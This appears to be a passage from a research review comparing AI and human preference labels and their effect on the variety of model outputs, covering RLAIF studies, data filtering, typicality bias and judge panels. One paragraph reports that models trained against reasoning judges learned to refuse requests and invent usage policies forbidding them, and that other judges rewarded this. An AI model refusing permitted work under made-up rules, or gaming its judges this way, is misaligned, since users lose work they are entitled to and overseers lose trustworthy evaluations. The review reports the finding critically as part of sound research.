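### Soft labels and stock phrases

Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over both answer orders and used the result as the label, so their labels could be graded, unlike the all-or-nothing ones in the poem examples. On 18% of the summary pairs they tested, PaLM 2 Large preferred the summary in the same position even after the order was swapped. If it was about equally confident both times, the averaged label would be close to 50/50, and the reward model was probably trained to score those two summaries about equally.

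The human labels recorded only the winner of each pair, so the AI labels were softer for individual pairs. Human disagreement could appear only across pairs, when annotators made opposite choices about similar answers.

It isn't clear how soft the other 82% of the AI labels were. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, a step that had pushed the probabilities from Bai and colleagues' judge almost to 0 or 1. When Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 samples of reasoning for each pair, drawn at a temperature of 1, the judge's agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. They suspected that the sampled reasoning was worse, in which case it added noise rather than different preferences.

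Their only remark about repetition is an informal observation from reading summaries. Several from the RLAIF model ended with "How do I get over this?", although the posts hadn't asked anything like that. A judge with fixed preferences could produce this pattern. If it tends to prefer summaries that close with a question, training would reward the policy for adding one everywhere.

The paper's examples show a similar habit in the RLHF model, though. For a post about a flirtatious boyfriend, the RLHF summary ends "What else can I do? Am I overreacting?" and the RLAIF summary ends with the same two questions in the opposite order. Nobody counted how often either model used such endings, which would have been a simple measure of variety across prompts. When people scored 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two models' scores didn't differ significantly.

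Lee and colleagues also compared two RLAIF models that differed only in the judge's prompt. One prompt contained only the question of which summary was better, while the other defined four aspects of quality and had the judge reason first. People preferred the model trained with the second prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after the adjustment for length. Changing the prompt therefore affected people's ratings more than switching from human to AI labels did. Any result about AI labels, including a future one about variety, will be specific to the judge and prompt used.

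A model trained on both human and AI labels did no better than one trained on human labels alone. The first beat the starting model 71% of the time and the second 74%, and the difference wasn't significant.

### Other comparisons of human and AI labels

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared people with GPT-3.5 on answers written by Alpaca 7B, a small open model. Both rated answers from 1 to 7 and chose between answers in pairs. The ratings and choices conflicted on 58% of pairs for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5. These rates are so high partly because ties are included, so an annotator who rates both answers 5 and then prefers one counts as inconsistent.

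On 500 pairs, GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, and a fourth person did so 62.7% of the time. On ratings, GPT-3.5 typically differed from the average of the three people by 0.9 points, and the fourth person by 1.08. But GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6 and fewer than 5% a 7, whereas people gave many 7s. Ratings that stay near the middle of people's range will be close to their average even if they don't reflect the same preferences.

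A compressed scale doesn't by itself narrow what a developer selects, because best-of-n selection uses only the ranking. Bansal and colleagues' closest measure of variety is the number of different words in each answer. Preferred and rejected answers hardly differed on it, whether people or GPT-3.5 had chosen. But it measures variety within one answer, and a hundred preferred answers could each have a rich vocabulary and still resemble one another. The study also doesn't compare models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels. The researchers had only about 6,000 human labels, so they trained all their reward models on GPT-3.5's feedback.

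*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) comes closer to changing only the labels. It compares models trained on an Anthropic dataset with the original labels, random labels, or labels from a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. With DPO, human evaluators clearly preferred the original labels. The probe-labelled version of Gemma 3 4B won 21.7% of comparisons with the original-label version and lost 60.9%, while the probe-labelled version of Llama 3.2 3B won 20.9% and lost 65.1%. With IPO, the probe labels did better than the original ones.

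That reversal fits the earlier point that the training method can matter as much as the labels. But it is based on four evaluators and 250 pairs of answers, and a probe differs from a prompted judge with its own preferences. The outcomes are again wins, ties and losses.

Much of the research on AI feedback doesn't compare it with human feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong model is more useful as a judge or as a writer of example answers. On the same prompts, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude usually raised win rates by more than ten points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4 or Claude did as well or better.

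The effect of who writes the answers on variety is easily confused with the effect of who labels them. In each of Sharma and colleagues' preference pairs, one answer came from the strong or weak "teacher" model and the other from the model in training. If a model trained this way wrote in a narrow style, the teacher's answers could be the cause, regardless of who labelled the pairs. Sharma and colleagues measured win rates on AlpacaEval, and they warn against applying their conclusions to human feedback.

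Despite its title, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated AI labels. The researchers flipped 40% of a dataset's labels at random, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In one of the three tasks, even the "human" labels came from GPT-4o mini. The random flips make the simulated judge much less consistent than people, whereas the concern about variety is that an AI judge is more consistent than people.

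Their correction method is more relevant than their experiments. It uses the pairs that have both kinds of label to estimate how much the AI labels distort the training loss, then subtracts that estimate. In the sentiment task of writing positive film reviews, the corrected model beat the starting model 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a model trained on the uncorrected mixture and 96.1% for one trained on clean labels.

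Their theory represents human preference as the probability that a person prefers one answer, so in principle the method could restore disagreement as well as remove errors. If people split 60/40 in favor of A and the judge always chooses A, the judge's labels overstate support for A by 40 points, and a perfect correction would restore the split. But the method needs the fewest human labels when the judge and the human label rarely differ, and on a 60/40 pair they must differ at least 40% of the time. Human labels are therefore hardest to replace on the pairs where disagreement matters most.

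*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts and training method fixed and changed only which model acted as judge. Models trained with judges that reason before scoring converged on one routine. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and declared the refusal appropriate. Other model judges scored this routine so highly that a small Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had turned off the KL penalty by default, so nothing in the objective discouraged the models from doing so. The experiment had no arm trained on human labels, so we can't tell whether those labels would have prevented this, although it's hard to imagine many people preferring an invented refusal to a story.

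The missing experiment would be a modest extension of the one by Lee and colleagues. It would sample several answers to each prompt from both trained models. The two models should be equally far from the reference model, because otherwise a difference in variety might only mean that one had been trained more heavily. A third model, trained on the majority choice of several people, would separate the effect of human judgement from the effect of keeping individual votes. All three should be compared with the starting model, since *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that training on human preferences can also reduce variety.

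Model judges might even help measure variety. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge's assessments of stories, including their genre, tone and style, agreed with combined human labels 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. On the measures related to variety, the judge's agreement rate was slightly higher than the human one, perhaps because combining the human labels had removed differences between annotators.

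### Filtering instruction data by score

Model judges also select data more directly, by scoring the example answers that developers use for ordinary fine-tuning. The best-known early case is AlpaGasus (2023). According to *M-DaQ* (2025), ChatGPT scored each of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, and AlpaGasus kept only those that scored at least 4.5. About 9,000 remained, and a model trained on them followed instructions better than one trained on the full set.

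Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, tested how such a filter affects variety. They took the 3,000 Alpaca examples with the highest ChatGPT scores from AlpaGasus and compared them with 3,000 random ones. They extracted the main verb and its object from each instruction, such as "write" and "poem". The highest-scoring examples had less varied verb–object pairs than the random sample.

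Their numerical measure of variety is the facility location function:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{sim}(a, v)$$

Here $V$ is the full dataset, $A$ is the selected part, and sim is the similarity between the embeddings of two instructions. For every instruction in the full dataset, the function finds the most similar instruction in the selection and adds up these similarities. Suppose the dataset has 50 poem requests and 50 tax questions, with a similarity of 1 within a subject and 0 between subjects. A selection of ten poem requests scores 50, because nothing in it resembles the tax questions, while a selection of just one poem request and one tax question scores 100.

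The researchers then selected examples by a weighted sum of this measure and the quality score. Putting more weight on quality reduced variety, but they could increase variety considerably with little loss of quality. They found similar trade-offs in their other datasets.

This is direct evidence that filtering by a model judge's scores can narrow data, but it doesn't show that model judges narrow it more than people do. ChatGPT scored only the Alpaca data. For the other four datasets, the scores came from a reward model trained on Anthropic's human preference labels, and selecting for quality reduced variety there too. Any scorer that prefers some tasks to others will have this effect. The measure also covers only the instructions, so it reflects the range of tasks, not the range of styles in the answers.

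The effects on the trained models were mixed. Averaged over the five datasets, choosing examples by quality raised the average reward score by 11.6% compared with random selection. But on the hardest tenth of prompts, judged by Claude 2, it did worse than random selection in two of the five. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the loss of variety caused this. On a scale where 1 means an even contest, the score dropped from 0.931 to 0.873 for Alpaca and only from 1.057 to 1.052 for the other dataset. Alpaca is also the only dataset scored by ChatGPT, so we can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the data.

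A judge's scores can also be too coarse to narrow the data much. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) used ChatGPT's scores to pick the 4,200 best examples from the WizardLM dataset. Only 172 had the top score of 5, so the other 4,028 were drawn at random from those that scored 4.5. With finer scores, the examples the judge rated highest would have filled those places.

A score for one example takes no account of the others. If a dataset holds ten near-copies of an excellent poem, all ten get a high score and are kept. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods that score examples individually offer only crude rules for judging a whole dataset, such as averaging the scores or keeping the top k.

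Developers often add a separate step to protect variety, so a model judge with consistent preferences needn't determine how varied the final dataset is. DEITA, an early method, uses a small LLaMA model to predict quality scores. *Diversity as a Reward* (2025) describes two versions of DEITA. One keeps the examples with the highest predicted quality, while the full version also scores complexity and adds examples one at a time, skipping redundant ones. According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a typical approach today is to filter in stages, for instance by quality and then by variety.

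Newer methods make variety part of the selection rule. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) selects 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset. Its rule weights each example by its DEITA quality score, but an example adds less when the selection already covers its concepts well. Of the methods compared, this one produced the selection with the highest average quality score and the highest effective rank, which, like the Vendi score, estimates the number of independent ways in which items differ. Models trained on this selection outperformed those trained on a random selection or on all 939,000 examples. At least by these measures, a dataset can score highly with one judge and still be varied.

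Cui and colleagues also noticed that the DEITA scorer prefers shorter examples, so they set quotas for different lengths. Without such quotas, filtering by score could remove a style of answer as well as a range of topics. Other model judges prefer longer examples. *M-DaQ* cites experiments in which strong model judges preferred models trained on just the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples to those trained on more carefully selected data. A developer who switched scorers could end up with a dataset that is just as narrow but has longer answers.

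A simpler remedy is to group similar examples into clusters and keep the best-scoring ones in each. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found that clustering improved most of the score-based methods it tested, though sometimes only slightly. For one method, LESS, the average benchmark score rose from 50.79% to 51.26%. The paper also reports that random selection often beat the more elaborate methods, and attributes this to random selection preserving the original spread of the data.

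Benchmark gains of this kind are only indirect evidence about variety, and selecting for variety alone can produce worse models. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models trained on the most varied examples did worse than models trained on the longest ones in all three datasets. All of this work also measures how good a trained model's answers are rather than how varied they are. A model trained on fewer kinds of task might well give answers to any one prompt that are just as varied as before.

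## Do human labels narrow outputs too, and what else does?

Training on human preference labels can make a model's answers much more alike. In summarisation, the task with the best evidence, models lost much of their variety after training on people's choices. None of these experiments included a matching model trained on AI labels, so they can't show which kind of label narrows outputs more. They do show that a model can give uniform answers without having been trained on a uniform judge's labels.

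### Summaries before and after human feedback

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first thorough tests in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Their models are now small and old, but later studies have reused the method.

They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and ran PPO with a β of 0.05, a penalty about as weak as the one Lee and colleagues used. An earlier team had contracted the annotators and given them a list of criteria for a good summary, which leaves less room for personal taste than asking people what they like.

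To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and calculated three scores:

- the share of distinct n-grams, adjusted for length
- the average distance between sentence embeddings
- a logic score from a classifier that detects when one sentence implies or contradicts another, where more contradictions count as more variety

They compared the 16 summaries of one post with each other, and also compared summaries of different posts.

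After training on human preferences, a model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts lost much less variety. The logic score hardly changed in either case, which is reassuring because two accurate summaries of the same post shouldn't contradict each other. OPT models of five sizes showed the same trends. The paper shows the losses in bar charts without exact figures.

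Part of the loss of variety depended on how training used the labels. Best-of-16 selection used the same reward model, and therefore the same human labels, but its summaries were at least as varied across posts as the fine-tuned model's. Kirk and colleagues didn't report this comparison for summaries of a single post, where selection would be more likely to reduce variety.

They also tried a stronger KL penalty. Quality fell, as expected, but so did the variety among summaries of the same post. According to the exact solution, a large enough β should return the policy to the fine-tuned model, with all its variety. PPO evidently doesn't follow that solution closely, so the poem examples, which assume it, are a poor guide to how much variety real training loses.

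For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's models, which Dubois and colleagues had fine-tuned on answers from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and then trained on labels from their screened annotators. Initial tests showed no meaningful difference in variety before and after preference training. Kirk and colleagues suspect their measures are at fault, since these suit short texts and preference training lengthened the answers. The AlpacaFarm model may also have had less variety to lose, because it had learned from one model's answers, while the summarisation model had learned from the writing of many Reddit users.

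*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives exact figures for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same human comparisons. The average embedding distance between summaries of the same text was 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, 0.24 after DPO, and 0.32 after ORPO, which combines fine-tuning on winning answers with a preference term and needs no reference model.

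Training on human labels nearly halved variety but improved the summaries, at least according to a model judge. The judge preferred the fine-tuned model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 59.6% of the time, and the DPO model's 89.9% of the time. The drop in variety was measured by average embedding distance, which Su and colleagues advise against, but variety in wording fell too. A more serious limit is that both studies use the same human labels for the same task, so they count as one piece of evidence about human annotators, not two.

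### A taste that most people share

Disagreement between annotators protects variety only where their tastes differ. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly everyone tends to prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They base this on psychology findings, including that people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily processed text more truthful.

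Their model adds a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is. The log-probability of the answer under a base model (one with no fine-tuning) stands for how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out. Putting this reward into the exact solution for the policy gives

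$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If α is above zero, then γ is above 1 and training exaggerates the reference model's existing tendencies. Suppose two poems are equally good and the reference model writes the more conventional one 60% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the trained policy writes the conventional poem 94% of the time.

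The value of 0.57 in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, which has separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The paper tests whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating in 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, which corresponds to winning about 59% of the time instead of 50%. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

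These estimates need rescaling before they go into the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer and the researchers estimated α from the average per token (a word or part of a word). For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, γ is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the conventional poem's share rises from 60% to 61% instead of to 94%.

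The bias could still matter a lot when one kind of text is clearly more predictable, word for word, than another. Suppose half of the annotators like rhyme and half dislike it, but they all lean slightly towards familiar imagery, which wins 59% of comparisons. The votes on rhyme cancel out, so the reward model learns no gap between rhymed and unrhymed poems, but it learns a gap of 0.36 in favour of familiar imagery. At β = 0.1, that gap raises the share of poems with such imagery from 50% to 97%. The annotators' labels therefore narrow the model even though disagreement about rhyme is as high as it can be. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve a bias that annotators share (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026).

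### How well does typicality explain the narrowing?

The HelpSteer test matched answers for correctness but not for other qualities. A clear, relevant answer may be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct but rambling one, and α would then partly measure a reasonable preference for better answers. The estimate is also an average over annotators, so some of them may prefer unusual text.

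In a second test, Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked how often five base models gave the higher probability to the answer that annotators had preferred. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Agreement with base models |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

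The lowest TL;DR figure could be due to chance, since the margin of error with 2,500 pairs is about two percentage points. Kirk and colleagues found their losses of variety using TL;DR, so the clearest case of narrowing after human feedback has the weakest sign of typicality bias. Something else probably caused much of that narrowing, such as the way training amplifies a majority preference.

GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback favoured probable text about as often as people's labels did in HelpSteer2. This suggests that typicality bias affects human labels as well as those from model judges. The datasets contain different answers, though, so showing whether people or models have the stronger bias would require both to label the same pairs.

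The paper is best known for its remedy, a prompt that asks for several answers along with their probabilities. A model asked repeatedly for one joke about coffee may produce the same pun about being "mugged" every time, but it gives five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time.

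This shows that the model can still produce varied answers, but not that typicality bias had concentrated them, because the prompt should help whatever the cause. Asking for probabilities may also be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request had a coverage score of 92.8% and the version with probabilities 87.2%. With Llama 8B, the scores were 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

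### Learning from another model's answers

A model's outputs can also become uniform because the answers it learns from are uniform. The domain-shift study tested training on human labels and also pseudo-labelling, in which a larger "teacher" model wrote summaries of news articles. The researchers marked the teacher's summary as the winner and the original human-written one as the loser, without having a judge compare them. They used the teacher's summaries for both fine-tuning and preference training.

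The average embedding distance dropped to 0.07–0.08 with DPO and two similar methods, compared with 0.24 for DPO on the human-labelled Reddit data. Some of the drop may come from the change to news articles, because a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries from both sources scored 0.31, compared with 0.46 for Reddit alone. With the same answers and labels in the teacher data, PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO, a related reinforcement learning method, scored 0.25, so the training method made roughly a threefold difference.

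The pseudo-labelled models' summaries also show clear traces of the teacher's style. About 10% of them used one template, "The article discusses" followed by what the author argues or describes, as did 10.5% of the teacher's own summaries. The rate was about 0.2% in the human-written summaries and in the output of models trained on the Reddit data. People's choices between other summaries are very unlikely to have taught the model that template.

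This doesn't fully separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the labels. A rule that always picks the teacher's summary is as consistent as any judge could be, so the labels pushed the model towards the same style as the fine-tuning did. A judge might not have detected the problem, because each summary was fluent on its own. On news articles, the model judge preferred the pseudo-labelled DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 78.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the DPO model trained on Reddit data.

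### Tracing Olmo 3 through its training

Karouzos and colleagues studied where variety disappears during training, using Olmo 3, an open family of language models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They followed two versions, Think and Instruct, across 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming and creative writing. Both versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

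The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Think's fine-tuning data contained about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Supervised fine-tuning uses no preference labels, so they can't explain Think's 62-point loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to how alike the two teachers' answers were, and recommend learning from several differently trained models when variety matters.

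The number of teachers is only one of the differences, however. Instruct's examples left out the reasoning and added tasks such as calling software functions. Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the Think model that had already lost 62 points. Further training on different data restored some of the variety, consistent with the finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety. But Instruct finished with slightly less variety than Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when and how sharply variety fell, but not the level it reached.

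Instruct's 23-point loss during DPO is weak evidence against model judges. Its preference data included pairs that GPT had judged, and Think's didn't, but Instruct's data also added conversations with several turns, and Instruct entered DPO with 62% of the base model's variety, compared with 38% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues consider this starting point more important than the differences in preference data. When the winning and losing answers are both close to what a model already writes, DPO has little to change. The study also didn't test human labels, so even if GPT's labels caused the whole loss, human labels might have caused one just as large.

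Six other versions of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Versions rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%, and the one rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99%. An automatic check is at least as consistent as a model judge, but it accepts any answer that meets the requirement, so consistency by itself needn't narrow a model much. The risk comes from a scorer that consistently ranks one acceptable answer above another. The variety in these versions came with lower quality. They scored 50% to 61% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

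The Olmo 3 results also depend heavily on the measure. On creative-writing prompts, Think's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only n-grams would have concluded that training made the stories far more varied. On PRISM, a dataset of contested topics, Think lost 78% of its embedding distance but still contradicted itself fairly often across samples. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of viewpoints or just incoherence.

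### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

Some of the answers that disappear in training are wrong. A base model that gives 16 different answers to a sum will score as varied, but at least 15 of those answers are wrong, and losing them is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) for the view that the loss of variety is mostly this kind of quality control.

They tested the idea on six tasks where a program can check the answer. For each task, they compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct answers only. Whatever loss remains among the correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors:

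| Task | Real narrowing | Removed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 17% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% | 36–43% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% | Over 90% |

So the quality-control view is almost right for one set of programming problems and mostly wrong for following instructions. The method can't be applied to stories, because no program can check whether a story is correct. Among 16 sampled stories, the effective number of different ones fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Many of the base model's stories were probably bad, but we can't tell from a single judge's verdicts which were bad and which were good but appealed to a minority.

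Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted variety only among answers good enough to use. For 108 open-ended programming tasks, they treated a program as valid if it ran without errors on all test inputs, and two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs. By this measure, preference-tuned models produced more variety than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning. But when invalid programs were left out of the calculation entirely, the preference-tuned models' programs were less varied.

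Both results can be true because preference training raised the share of valid programs. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 work and all 20 do different things. A tuned model writes 90 that work, but they do only 45 different things. Half of the tuned model's working programs are repeats, but the user still gets more than twice as many different working programs.

The same claim is less secure for creative writing. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The score for a pair was the product of the two quality ratings and one minus the similarity. Two stories with a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.13, while two with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.24. A model can therefore score higher with stories that are much more alike, if the judge rates their quality higher. Because the score depends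 on one model judge's quality ratings, it can't show whether such judges suppress other tastes.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

Of the possible causes of narrower outputs, preference training itself has the strongest evidence. Kirk and colleagues and the domain-shift study both measured models before and after training on human labels, and both found large losses of variety despite using different models and training methods. A plausible explanation, based on theory, is that training amplifies majority preferences. The main weakness of the evidence is that both studies used the same summarisation labels, and the one test on longer answers found no clear effect.

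The source of the answers comes next, because it accompanies the largest losses of variety and the copied template is hard to explain otherwise. It is much less certain that adding teachers would help, because no experiment varied only their number and Instruct ended up no more varied than Think.

Removing errors accounts for a large, measured share of the loss of variety in programming and a smaller share in maths. It is a weak explanation for the loss in creative writing and questions of opinion, where variety matters most and researchers have no independent check on quality.

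Typicality bias ranks lower because the size of its effect on a trained model is uncertain, although there is good evidence that preference labels favour predictable text. To measure the effect, researchers would need to remove the bias from a set of labels, retrain the model and check whether its outputs became more varied.

A model judge's consistency has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies changed only the judge.

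## Can varied judgement be built into model judging?

Developers can add variety to model judging by using different judges or by changing how they turn a judge's scores into training data. The second approach has better evidence so far, because researchers have trained models that way and found their outputs more varied. Studies of the first approach, which use panels of judges or simulated people, mostly compare the labels with human ones and don't train a model on them.

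### Panels of different models

A majority vote discards the disagreement within a panel of model judges, as it does with human annotators. If three of five judges always prefer rhymed poems and two always prefer unrhymed ones, the panel always picks rhymed poems, just as one judge with that preference would, but costs five times as much to run. Averaging the judges' scores doesn't help with best-of-n selection either, because the average of fixed preferences is also fixed.

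To preserve the judges' differences in the training data, the developer can pick one of the five at random for each pair, as AlpacaFarm did with its pool of 13. This takes one call per pair, and about 60% of the labels then favour rhyme. The developer can also ask all five and record their vote as a soft label of 0.6. A reward model learns the same gap on average from either kind of label, but soft labels are less noisy and take five calls per pair. For best-of-n selection, the developer has to pick a judge at random, because only one poem per prompt is kept and a single poem can't reflect a split vote.

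Most research on panels of AI judges aims to reach a single, more accurate verdict rather than preserve varied judgement. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets and cost less than a seventh as much.

How much a panel adds depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. Independent judges would reach the same variance with only

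$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

members. Thirteen judges with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as about 1.6 independent votes, and with a correlation of 0.2 they count as about 3.8. As the panel grows, the number approaches $1/\rho$, so judges with a correlation of 0.6 can never provide more than 1.7 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Most of the tests concerned inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A judge's answer counted as an error when it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same tasks with a much larger panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a commercial use, labelling products for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers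 preferences between answers.

| Study | Task | Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Inference | 9 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Kohli | Choosing the better answer | 9 | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Inference | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Labelling products | 21 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Choosing the better answer | 10 | 3.5 |

Rewording the prompt adds little variety. Kohli's panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 votes with different wording, label order or temperature, and dropped to 1.94 when the judges reasoned before answering. The evidence on using different model families is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so a new family added more variety than a new prompt. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. A developer would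 do better to measure the correlation between judges' errors than to assume that models from different companies judge differently.

Effective votes are also an imperfect measure of variety. The formula counts a judge as wrong when it agrees with a human minority, even if that minority's taste is reasonable. Thirteen judges that chose at random would have uncorrelated errors and count as 13 votes, but they would add only label noise.

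Li and colleagues also measured how closely a panel of AI judges splits the way people do. They compared the share of judges choosing each label with the shares among 100 people, then worked out how many randomly chosen people would estimate those shares equally well. On the three inference tasks, the 32 judges did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. On 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity, another panel of 32 did about as well as 1.5 people. They estimate that adding any number of similar judges would raise the inference figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On these tasks, a developer could learn at least as much about how people split by asking four people as by using these panels.

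Choosing a panel's judges for their differences helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The best swaps raised their measure of panel diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while those they replaced ranked in the top six and largely duplicated one another. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the gain may not carry over to new items.

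A panel can also be less accurate than its best judge. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 points on one inference dataset and 2.5 on another, and tied on the third. But developers need human labels to find out which judge is best. They may not need a large panel, since five of the nine judges provided 90% of the effective votes.

### Simulating particular people

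If model judges resemble one another too closely, a developer might ask one model to imitate many different people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators and the Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Each annotator judged 100 pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing one answer or "neutral". They then watched a replay of their work and explained their choices aloud.

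For each person and task, the researchers reserved 40 judgements as possible examples and tested the simulation on the other 60. They showed a language model one to eight examples of the person's choices. The model first predicted whether that person would have a preference and then, if so, which answer they would prefer.

Without any examples, the model judges matched a person's choices on average 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. Examples raised these averages to 48.0% and 51.0%. The researchers' recommended set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken explanations, reached 58.1% and 55.8%, which was 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model without examples. Some of the average gain depended on using the person's own examples, because someone else's examples gave results 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness.

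A harder test for the simulation is predicting a person's choice when it differs from the majority of the three annotators who had judged the pair, which happened on 20% to 23% of items. PersonaJudge predicted 36.7% of those choices on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority would score zero. But picking among the three options at random would score 33.3%, so PersonaJudge did only slightly better than chance on the items where individual taste should show. However, they report that the simulated departures from the majority tended to match the person's own.

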